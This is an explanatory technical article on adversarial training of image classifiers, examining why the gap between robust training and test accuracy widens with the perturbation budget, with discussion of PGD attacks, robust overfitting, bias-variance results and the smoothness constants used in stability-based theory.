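# Why the robust generalization gap grows with the perturbation budget in adversarial training

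## Adversarial training and the robust generalization gap

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixels differ by amounts that a person would barely notice. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, replaces each training image with the worst altered copy it can find within a fixed limit, called the perturbation budget ε, and fits the classifier to those copies. Classifiers trained this way often label nearly all of the altered training images correctly but do much worse on altered images they have not seen. This difference is the robust generalization gap, and it tends to widen as ε grows. In the leading mathematical explanation, the widening depends on how quickly the gradient of the training loss changes with the input. Other explanations involve the amount of data, the complexity of the classifier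 or the attack itself.

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers written θ. The loss l(θ, z) scores how badly the network with parameters θ does on an example z, which consists of an image and its label. For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ, written ∇l, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats such steps, each time on one training example or a small batch picked at random:

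θ ← θ − α ∇l(θ, z)

Here α is the step size, or learning rate.

Most later work has kept the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave to adversarial training. It puts the adversarial loss in place of the ordinary one:

h(θ, z) = max l(θ, z′), over all inputs z′ within ε of z

Training then minimizes the average of h over the training set. Only the image part of z changes, not the label. At ε = 0, z′ can only be z, so h equals l. Adversarial training then reduces to ordinary training, as Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) point out in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*.

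The formula nests one optimization problem inside another. For the current parameters, an attack searches for the input that maximizes the loss. SGD then updates the parameters using the gradient of the ordinary loss at that input. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this update is in a descent direction for h if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds in practice, because the common ReLU unit is not differentiable at zero and attacks find only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the adversarial training loss still fell steadily.

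### Projected gradient descent and the choice of budget

"Within ε" requires a measure of distance, most commonly the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. The standard attack under this norm is projected gradient descent (PGD). Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) describe it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* as a sign step followed by a clipping step.

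1. Add a random perturbation to the image, inside the budget.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original, so that it differs by exactly ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

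The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε. PGD takes smaller steps, so it can follow the loss as it curves. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained on CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. The steps total 20/255 and the allowed range is 16/255 wide, so a pixel that starts at one edge can reach the other.

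To test whether PGD approximates the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not find much higher losses, though it cannot exclude a rare perturbation with a far higher loss.

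Budgets are written as fractions of 255 because computers store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 levels, about 3 percent of the range. Researchers pick budgets at which the true label should stay the same. On that basis, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the budgets for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

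The assumption that attacked images keep their original labels is only roughly true. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small human study on CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network at a budget of 8/255. They estimated that about 10 percent of attacked images no longer fit their original label, which puts human accuracy near 90 percent. Some of the errors counted against a classifier at this budget are therefore due to labels that no longer fit the images.

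### Robust accuracy, the gap and the split of the risk

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A better attack can only lower the count, so any measured figure is an upper bound. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack tends to give figures about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

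Robust training accuracy is this share on the training images, and robust test accuracy is the share on held-out images. The robust generalization gap, measured in accuracy, is the first minus the second. Both measured accuracies are upper bounds on the true values, so a weak attack can make the gap look too large or too small.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave an early example of the gap. Its CIFAR-10 network fitted the training set completely, even under attack, but reached only 47 percent robust accuracy on the test set, about 50 points lower. The same approach on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gave around 90 percent robust accuracy and a small gap. The size of the gap therefore depends on the data as well as the min-max formula.

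Theory works with the loss. Let R_D(θ) be the expected adversarial loss on a fresh example from the data distribution D, and R_S(θ) the average adversarial loss on the training set S. Three sets of parameters come into it: θ̂, which training actually produces; θ_D, which minimizes R_D; and θ_S, which minimizes R_S. The excess risk is the amount by which the trained network falls short of the best possible one. Wang and colleagues split it into four parts, as do Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*:

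R_D(θ̂) − R_D(θ_D) =
(R_D(θ̂) − R_S(θ̂)) + (R_S(θ̂) − R_S(θ_S)) + (R_S(θ_S) − R_S(θ_D)) + (R_S(θ_D) − R_D(θ_D))

The four parts sum to the excess risk because the intermediate terms cancel. The third part cannot be positive, because θ_S minimizes the loss on the training set. The fourth averages to zero over random draws of S, because θ_D does not depend on S. In expectation, the excess risk is therefore at most the sum of the first two parts, E_gen + E_opt. The generalization part, E_gen, is the robust generalization gap in terms of loss. The optimization part, E_opt, is the gap between the training loss reached and the lowest possible training loss. Wang and colleagues concentrate on E_gen, partly because experiments had already found E_opt to be small.

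### Quantities that resemble the gap

Robust overfitting is the concept most easily confused with the robust generalization gap. Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust test error fell to 43.2 percent shortly after the first learning rate cut, then rose to 51.4 percent by the end of training, while robust training loss kept falling. That 8.2-point rise measures how much test error worsened during training, whereas the gap is the difference between robust test and training error at a single point in training. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using robust generalization for whether low robust training error carries over to test data and robust overfitting for what continued training does to test performance.

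In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) attribute a large gap to test error rising while training error falls. Early stopping ends training at the best epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but Xiao and colleagues observe that a large gap remains even with this and similar remedies.

The difference between clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) and robust accuracy uses only test images, so it does not show how well a classifier fitted its training set. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, they average 87.49 percent clean and 53.44 percent robust accuracy, so the attack lowers accuracy by about 34 points. Bunzel studies a different quantity, the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training, which averages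 7.59 points relative to ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

Adversarial training can also fail to fit the training set. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn an accurate classifier from clean images. Such a network has practically no generalization gap. Its E_opt need not be large either, because E_opt compares the network only with the best one its architecture allows, which may be poor.

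The table gives invented figures for three ten-class classifiers, with accuracies in percent and differences in percentage points. Clean accuracy is measured at the end of training, and the shortfall is 100 minus robust training accuracy.

| Classifier | Clean test | Robust training, end | Robust test, best epoch | Robust test, end | Gap at end | Robust overfitting | Clean minus robust | Training shortfall |
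|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 98 | 53 | 46 | 52 | 7 | 39 | 2 |
| B | 84 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 34 | 25 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Classifier A fits its training images and overfits. B has a sizeable gap without overfitting. C assigns every image the same label and has the smallest gap of the three. Robust test error is the shortfall (robust training error) plus the gap, which is 2 + 52 = 54 for A and 25 + 25 = 50 for B. This matters when ε varies, because a larger budget can make the training images too hard to fit. The shortfall then grows, and the gap may even shrink while the classifier gets worse.

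### Gaps in loss and gaps in accuracy

Theorems usually bound the gap in loss (robust test loss minus robust training loss), while experiments usually report the gap in accuracy. Xiao and colleagues prove bounds on the expected loss gap but plot robust training and test accuracy. *Concave Certificates* (2026) likewise pairs a theory of risk with MNIST experiments that record the accuracy gap at each budget.

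The robust generalization gaps in loss and accuracy often move together, but they don't have to. Suppose a network misclassifies an attacked test image, giving the correct label a probability of 0.2. Its cross-entropy loss on that image is about 1.6. If further training lowers the probability to 0.01, the loss rises to about 4.6 while accuracy is unchanged. Also, an upper bound on either gap can grow with ε even if the gap itself does not.

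Such theorems also need assumptions about how smoothly the loss varies. A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input (|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs). The Hessian of the loss is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The stability-based explanation requires the gradient and the Hessian to be Lipschitz continuous in the input, with constants L_z and H_z respectively.

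### Comparing one budget with another

The robust generalization gaps reported at 4/255 and 8/255 normally belong to two different networks, each trained and tested at its own budget. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, trained separate networks at budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255, 8/255 and 10/255. Any two points on the resulting curve therefore differ in both the network and the test budget.

In a different experiment, Mądry and colleagues trained a network at one budget and attacked it at many. For a fixed network, h cannot fall as ε grows, and robust accuracy cannot rise, because the larger set of perturbations contains the smaller one. This holds for both training and test images, so the gap between their robust accuracies can widen or narrow. A stronger attack therefore does not guarantee a wider gap, even when the network is not retrained.

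The gap cannot keep widening forever. Mądry and colleagues note that when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy can be at most 10 percent on both training and test images, which leaves hardly any room for a gap.

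## How the measured gap changes with the budget

Wang and colleagues measured the robust generalization gap in accuracy at budgets from 0 to 8/255 under the L-infinity norm, training a separate network for each budget. They used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, and trained it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet (a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet).

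The gap was already large at a budget of 2/255, which lets each colour value change by at most two levels, or 0.8 percent of its range. It grew further at larger budgets. Wang and colleagues plot these results but don't tabulate them, so the upward trend is clearer than the size of each increase.

Their attack took ten PGD steps of size ε/4, both in training and in measuring accuracy. The step size is proportional to the budget, so ten steps can cover the same fraction of the allowed range at 8/255 as at 2/255. The attack might still end up further from the true maximum loss at 8/255 than at 2/255, since the loss can curve more over a larger range.

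Wang and colleagues attribute the large gap at 2/255 to L_z and H_z, the constants that limit how fast the gradient and Hessian of the loss change with the input. In their account, these constants multiply ε, so even a small budget can have a large effect. But their experiments measure neither constant. Their account predicts that the gap grows with the budget, but so does the view that larger budgets require more training images. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing the smoothness of the loss while holding the budget fixed.

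### How the gap opens during training

Xiao and colleagues recorded robust accuracy at each epoch, so their curves also show when the gap opens. They trained a network similar to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, at their five budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. They kept the learning rate fixed at 0.01 to match the setting of their theory. Robust training accuracy kept rising, but robust test accuracy began to fall at some epoch, and it fell faster at larger budgets.

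How fast robust test accuracy falls during training is better evidence about generalization than its level. A network tested at 10/255 faces a harder test than one tested at 2/255, so one would expect its robust test accuracy to be lower even if both generalized equally well. Within a single run, the test budget is the same at every epoch, so a harder test cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

The way accuracy fell during training also varied with the budget. At 2/255, the lost accuracy was close to proportional to the number of training steps T. At large budgets it was closer to proportional to √T, so that four times as many steps would only double it. These two rates match the upper and lower bounds in Xiao and colleagues' theory, but the match doesn't explain why the rate depends on the budget. The measured difference between two budgets therefore depends partly on how long the networks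 have trained.

A constant learning rate is unusual in practice. Xiao and colleagues reran the same five budgets with a stepped schedule (0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for 50 and 0.001 for 50) and a cyclic one (rising for 80 epochs, then falling to zero over the next 120). Robust overfitting also appeared under the stepped schedule, so it does not depend on a constant rate.

The robust generalization gap can widen long before robust test accuracy starts to fall. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues saw the gap grow throughout training. For the first 100 epochs, robust accuracy rose on both the training and test images, but faster on the training images. Robust test accuracy began to fall only when they cut the learning rate.

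### Robust overfitting at fixed budgets

Rice and colleagues give exact figures for the later fall, at one budget for each combination of dataset and norm. They used the L-infinity norm and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The table lists their error rates in percent. "Best" is the epoch with the lowest robust test error, and "end" is the average over the last five epochs.

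| Data | Norm | Budget | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, end | Rise | Clean test error, best | Clean test error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
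| SVHN | L2 | 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

The table's L2 and L-infinity budgets measure different things, so its rows do not form a single sweep over ε. The L2 budget of 128/255 is numerically sixteen times the L-infinity budget of 8/255, yet the rises are smaller under L2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each of them by 8/255 produces a change of L2 length 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of about 0.50. However, the L2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by the full 0.50, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

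Even within the L-infinity norm, datasets with larger budgets do not always show more overfitting. The budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, but the rise in robust error is nearly three times as large. The ImageNet figure deserves less weight than the others, however, because Rice and colleagues obtained it by continuing to train a publicly released network whose earlier schedule they did not know, and its final robust error fluctuated with a standard deviation of almost 9 points.

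Because of robust overfitting, the gap measured in a sweep over ε also depends on when each network is evaluated. Between the best epoch and the end of training, robust test error rises and robust training error falls, so the gap is larger at the end. If overfitting is faster at larger budgets, as Xiao and colleagues observed, the gap will probably grow more steeply with ε when networks are evaluated at the end of training than when they are evaluated at their best epochs.

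Choosing the best epoch by test accuracy is a little unfair, since it uses the test set to pick the network. Rice and colleagues checked how much this mattered by holding out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and using those to decide when to stop. With a smaller network than the one in the table, this gave a robust test error of 46.9 percent, against 46.7 percent for the best epoch chosen on the test set.

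They then tried other ways to prevent the overfitting, using the smaller network at 8/255. Blanking out a patch of each training image left a final robust test error of 48.8 percent, and blending pairs of images and their labels left 49.1 percent. Penalties on the size of the parameters did worse, at 53.0 and 55.2 percent. Smoother learning rate schedules made the error curves smoother, but the curves still turned upwards. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping alone, reaching 40.2 percent. Wider networks had lower robust test error, but at every width the final epoch was still significantly worse than the best one.

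### A larger budget and a smaller gap on MNIST

The gap depends on the dataset as well as on ε. Mądry and colleagues trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST at a budget of 0.3, or 76.5/255, which is almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Their robust test accuracy was still close to 90 percent, so the gap could be at most about 10 points even with perfect training accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues had a gap of about 50 points. It classified about 87 percent of clean test images correctly, so it failed to generalize mainly on attacked images.

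Schmidt and colleagues attribute the difference to the pixel values. Most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or almost fully white. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to no less than 0.7. A classifier can therefore undo the attack by first rounding every pixel to black or white, and for purely black and white images this works at any budget below 0.5. CIFAR-10 photographs contain many intermediate shades, so rounding would also destroy information in the image.

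They tested this by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters. One outputs zero for every pixel at or below ε, so an attacker cannot make a black pixel visible through it. The other responds only to pixels brighter than 1 − ε. With these filters, the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1, it reached nearly the best robustness then known, with no other change to the network or training. The same idea made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as expected if the benefit comes from MNIST's nearly binary pixels.

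The gap can also change while the images, network and budget stay practically the same. Wang and colleagues fixed the training budget at 4/255 and altered the CIFAR-10 training and test images beforehand, changing each colour value by up to 8/255. Three of their methods altered the images to make them easier to classify, and all three narrowed the robust generalization gap. When they varied the strength of one of these methods on CIFAR-100, stronger alterations gave narrower gaps.

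These results are consistent with the finding that the gap widens with ε on a given dataset, but they rule out a single curve that converts ε into a gap for all datasets. The smoothness account allows for this because, as Xiao and colleagues note, L_z depends on the dataset, the loss and the network. L_z might be smaller for MNIST, which would reconcile the account with the results, but without measurements of L_z on both datasets, this possibility is not evidence for the account.

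### Budgets too large to fit

A network can have a large gap only if it does well on its attacked training images, and it can no longer do so once the budget is large enough. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trained networks at L-infinity budgets up to 20/255 on CIFAR-10, and up to 16/255 on CIFAR-100 and on a set of ten ImageNet classes. They define the robust interpolation threshold as the smallest budget at which robust training error exceeds 2 percent. Below this threshold, the network fits nearly every attacked training image.

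The threshold depends on the network as well as the budget. Yu and colleagues varied the width of a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a fixed budget of 8/255. They found the threshold at a width factor of 4 (four times the standard number of channels per layer), and narrower networks could not fit the attacked training images. Their main CIFAR-10 network, with a width factor of 10, could fit them at 8/255 but not at 20/255. They trained on only half of the usual training set. Fewer images are easier to fit, so the threshold would probably lie at a smaller budget with the full set.

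Their curves do not measure the robust generalization gap directly, because they plot test error on clean images. Even so, one can extract a minimum for the gap from them. The clean image is itself one of the inputs that the attacker may choose, so robust test error is at least as high as clean test error. It follows that:

robust generalization gap ≥ clean test error − robust training error

Below the threshold, robust training error is at most 2 percent, so the gap is at least the clean test error minus 2 points. Clean test error increased with the budget, so this lower bound did too. This agrees with the sweep by Wang and colleagues and extends it to a different network.

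Above the threshold the inequality is less useful. If clean test error is 30 percent and robust training error is 20 percent, the gap must be at least 10 points, but it could be 50, depending on the robust test error. The clean curves therefore cannot show whether the gap keeps widening past the threshold. It must narrow eventually, since an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey. Yu and colleagues' largest budget is about 0.08, which leaves a wide range of larger budgets where the gap could peak. Sweeps that stop at 8/255 or 10/255 may cover only budgets where the gap is still growing.

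### Bias and variance

Yu and colleagues also split the clean test error into two components. Imagine training the same kind of network on many different training sets. Let f(x) be the list of probabilities that one of these networks gives to the classes for a test image x, let f̄(x) be the average of f(x) over all the networks, and let y be a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Then, averaging over test images and training sets:

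bias = average of ‖y − f̄(x)‖²

variance = average of ‖f(x) − f̄(x)‖²

average squared error = bias + variance

For example, suppose two networks classify an input into one of two classes, and they assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class. Their squared errors are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The average prediction for the correct class is 0.7, so the bias is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Each network differs from the average by 0.2 on both classes, so the variance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If both networks had assigned the correct class a probability of 0.3, the variance would be zero and all of the error would be bias.

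On all three datasets, bias increased steadily with the training budget and made up most of the error. Variance rose, peaked near the robust interpolation threshold, and then fell. The same pattern appeared when Yu and colleagues stopped training at epoch 100. Stopping early lowered the error at small budgets by reducing variance, while bias went up slightly.

High bias is surprising in a network that fits its training set, because a perfect fit usually goes with low bias and high variance. Yu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training regularizes the networks so strongly that they all make similar mistakes. They compare a larger budget to a narrower network because both make the training set harder to fit, and ordinary networks also have their highest variance at the width where they can only just fit the data. These are interpretations of the curves, and the experiments do not establish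 the mechanism.

The two curves test explanations more strictly than a single rising curve would. One popular picture is a poor guide to what happens with images, which have thousands of dimensions. In this picture, the boundary between classes has to wind around a box drawn about each training point, so a larger budget makes the boundary more jagged and more dependent on the particular sample. When Yu and colleagues built this setup with 20 training points in two dimensions, variance rose with ε throughout. With 200 points in 20 dimensions, variance peaked and then fell.

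The pattern also appeared without a neural network. Adversarially trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, had the same peak in variance at the threshold, although its bias dipped slightly before rising. Random noise could also replace the attack, as long as each pass through the data used fresh noise. When the researchers added noise to the images once and kept it fixed, both bias and variance rose throughout.

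The falling half of the variance curve need not contradict the smoothness account, because variance can be low while the gap is large. On the smoothness account, a larger budget reduces algorithmic stability, so replacing one training example changes the trained network more. Predictions might then be expected to vary more between training sets as the budget grows. But variance is measured on images that none of the networks trained on, while the gap depends on how much the loss on an image drops when that image is added to the training set. Networks could agree closely on unseen images, get many of them wrong, and still each fit their own training images, which would produce low variance and a large gap.

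### Testing every network against the same attack

A network trained at a larger budget can have a wider gap without being less robust to a given attack. Yu and colleagues repeated their decomposition on attacked CIFAR-10 test images, this time comparing networks with different training budgets at the same attack budget. Bias still rose with the training budget under weak attacks, but it fell under strong ones because networks trained at small budgets performed poorly against them.

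Schmidt and colleagues found much the same when they varied the training and test budgets separately on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For almost every test budget, training at the largest budget they tried gave the highest robust accuracy.

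## The smoothness constants and what they measure

The constants L_z and H_z, which multiply ε in the stability-based explanation, do not measure how vulnerable a network is to attack. They have no finite values for ReLU networks, which most of the experiments use.

### Five constants

Wang and colleagues make three assumptions about the ordinary loss l. Here ∇ and ∇² always mean the gradient and the Hessian with respect to the parameters θ. The first assumption limits how fast the loss changes:

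|l(θ₁, z) − l(θ₂, z)| ≤ L ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

The second limits how fast the gradient changes, first with the parameters and then with the input:

‖∇l(θ₁, z) − ∇l(θ₂, z)‖ ≤ L_θ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

‖∇l(θ, z₁) − ∇l(θ, z₂)‖ ≤ L_z ‖z₁ − z₂‖_p

The third does the same for the Hessian:

‖∇²l(θ₁, z) − ∇²l(θ₂, z)‖ ≤ H_θ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

‖∇²l(θ, z₁) − ∇²l(θ, z₂)‖ ≤ H_z ‖z₁ − z₂‖_p

A norm without a subscript is the L2 norm for a vector and, for a matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The subscript p marks the norm that defines the budget, usually L-infinity. Wang and colleagues put these conditions on l rather than on the adversarial loss h because h contains a maximum, so it is unreasonable to assume that h is smooth.

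L, L_θ and H_θ bound differences between two networks on the same example, while L_z and H_z bound differences between two images on the same network. L_z limits how much an attack can change an SGD step. The step is −α∇l, so moving the image by ε changes it by at most αεL_z. H_z limits how much the attack can change the curvature of the loss during training.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, write L_z as L_θx. Xiao and colleagues assume only L, L_θ and L_z, which is enough to show that the adversarial loss is approximately smooth with allowance η = 2εL_z. Wang and colleagues add the two Hessian constants.

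### Sensitivity of the loss to the input

Most of the literature on Lipschitz constants and robustness concerns a different number. Call it K, the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the input:

|l(θ, z₁) − l(θ, z₂)| ≤ K ‖z₁ − z₂‖_p

An attack within the budget can raise the loss by at most εK. Wang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of deep networks to the very large values K can take.

A similar constant for the network's output scores can prove that no L-infinity perturbation up to a certain size will change an image's predicted class. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abduweili and Liu, 2024) calculates that size by dividing the correct class's lead over the runner-up by twice the constant. L_z gives no such guarantee, because a network's training gradient can change a great deal while its prediction stays the same.

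The curvature of the loss in the input measures how fast the gradient with respect to the pixels changes as the pixels change, and so how well the straight steps of PGD follow the loss. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) bounds a similar quantity, the Lipschitz constant of a network's derivative with respect to one input, and presents the bound as the first of its kind.

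### The constants for logistic regression

Logistic regression is simple enough to work out all of these by hand. It has a vector of weights w, an image x and a label y that is +1 or −1. The margin is m = y w·x, positive when the classifier is right. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the logistic function, the loss and its gradient in the weights are:

l = ln(1 + e^(−m))

∇l = −y σ(−m) x

The image enters this gradient twice, once as the vector x and once through the margin. Differentiating with respect to x therefore gives two terms, where I is the identity matrix:

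∂(∇l)/∂x = −y σ(−m) I + σ′(m) x wᵀ

The first term stretches vectors by σ(−m). The second stretches them by at most σ′(m)‖x‖‖w‖. The slope σ′(m) equals σ(m)σ(−m) and peaks at 1/4, when m = 0. (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier work had put this maximum at 1.) So in the L2 norm, the gradient changes with the image at a rate of at most:

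σ(−m) + ‖x‖‖w‖/4

For H_z one starts from the Hessian, which is ∇²l = σ′(m) x xᵀ. If the image moves in the direction of a unit vector u, the Hessian changes at the rate:

y σ″(m) (w·u) x xᵀ + σ′(m) (u xᵀ + x uᵀ)

The second derivative is σ″ = σ′(1 − 2σ). Its largest absolute value is 1/(6√3), about 0.096, so the norm of the whole expression is at most ‖x‖/2 + ‖x‖²‖w‖/(6√3). The other constants follow in the same way. The table gives L2 bounds that hold at every margin.

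| Quantity | What changes | With what | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | loss | weights | ‖x‖ |
| L_θ | weight gradient | weights | ‖x‖²/4 |
| H_θ | weight Hessian | weights | ‖x‖³/(6√3) |
| L_z | weight gradient | image | 1 + ‖x‖‖w‖/4 |
| H_z | weight Hessian | image | ‖x‖/2 + ‖x‖²‖w‖/(6√3) |
| K | loss | image | ‖w‖ |
| Input curvature | image gradient | image | ‖w‖²/4 |

Two extreme cases show how L_z differs from K. In the first, all the weights are zero, so the classifier gives every image a probability of 1/2 and the loss is ln 2 under any attack. But the training gradient is −yx/2, so an attack still changes the training step by moving the gradient half as far as it moves the image.

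Now let ‖w‖ = 100, and take an image of length 1 that points in exactly the wrong direction, so that m = −100. Moving this image further in that direction raises the loss by 100 per unit of distance but changes the training gradient by only about 1. The gradient changes so little because σ(−m) is almost 1 and σ′(m) is almost 0.

The two kinds of sensitivity are still linked. In logistic regression, the slope of the loss in the image is σ(−m)‖w‖ and its slope in the weights is σ(−m)‖x‖, so each determines the other once ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are known. For networks with hidden layers, *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) proves a similar inequality that bounds the gradients in the input in terms of the gradients in the parameters. Smaller weights lower the bounds on both K and L_z, so if a penalty on the weights narrows the robust generalization gap, that result alone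 doesn't show which of the two constants mattered.

### The choice of norm

L_z depends on the norm in which one measures the change to the image. As with the CIFAR-10 budgets compared earlier, an L-infinity change of ε to an image with d colour values can have an L2 length of up to ε√d. If L_z(2) and L_z(∞) are the smallest valid constants in the two norms, it follows that:

L_z(2) ≤ L_z(∞) ≤ √d · L_z(2)

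On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so the same network can have an L-infinity constant about 55 times its L2 constant. The table converts some common budgets, with ImageNet photographs cropped to the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

| Data | Colour values d | √d | L-infinity budget | Largest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 4/255 | 6.1 |
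| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 |

A budget of 2/255 therefore seems too small to matter so much partly because the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any one colour value, while the training gradient responds to all 3,072 values together. Converting the budget to an L2 length does not by itself predict the gap, since MNIST has the largest L2 length in the table but a small gap.

In logistic regression one can see where the factor √d comes from. With an L-infinity budget, the bound on the gradient's rate of change becomes:

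σ(−m)√d + ‖x‖‖w‖₁/4

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The first term always picks up the full √d. How much the second grows depends on the classifier: if a single pixel carries all the weight, ‖w‖₁ equals ‖w‖, and if the weight is spread evenly, it is √d times as large. The same sum governs the attack itself. Liu and colleagues give the adversarial loss for logistic regression in closed form, and for L-infinity it is ln(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖₁)), so the attack simply lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁.

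None of this changes the theory as long as ε and L_z refer to the same norm. Multiplying an L-infinity budget by an L2 constant can make the product up to 55 times too small on CIFAR-10.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, u), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 as u passes zero. If a unit has input x and threshold b = 0.5, its output is max(0, x − b), and the derivative of that output with respect to b is 0 for x below 0.5 and −1 for x above. The inputs 0.4999 and 0.5001 differ by 0.0002, while their derivatives differ by 1, a ratio of 5,000. Inputs ten times closer together give a ratio of 50,000. The gradient of the loss has the same jump, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, so no finite L_z can bound the ratio.

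Wang and colleagues state that the assumption on L holds for ReLU networks, and that the other two hold when both the activation function and the loss are smooth, as with the sigmoid and cross-entropy. They leave a suitable version for ReLU networks to future work. Their experiments use ResNet-18, which is built from ReLUs, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to the networks whose gaps it is meant to explain.

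Xiao and colleagues defend the assumption by citing work on very wide ReLU networks, whose loss is "semi-smooth". But semi-smoothness describes how the loss responds to changes in the parameters, so it makes L_θ more plausible but has little relevance to L_z.

Liu and colleagues deal with the jumps directly, by adding a constant D to the inequality:

‖∇l(θ, z₁) − ∇l(θ, z₂)‖ ≤ L_z ‖z₁ − z₂‖_p + D

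With a similar constant for changes in the parameters, their bound on the adversarial loss still contains the term 2εL_z, so it still grows with the budget. This repair is reasonable, but if the parameters and images stay within a bounded region, a large enough D would allow L_z to be zero, and the budget would drop out of the bound. The repaired version supports the explanation only if D is small compared with εL_z. That may well be so in a wide network, where a perturbation flips many units and their small jumps add up to something like steady change.

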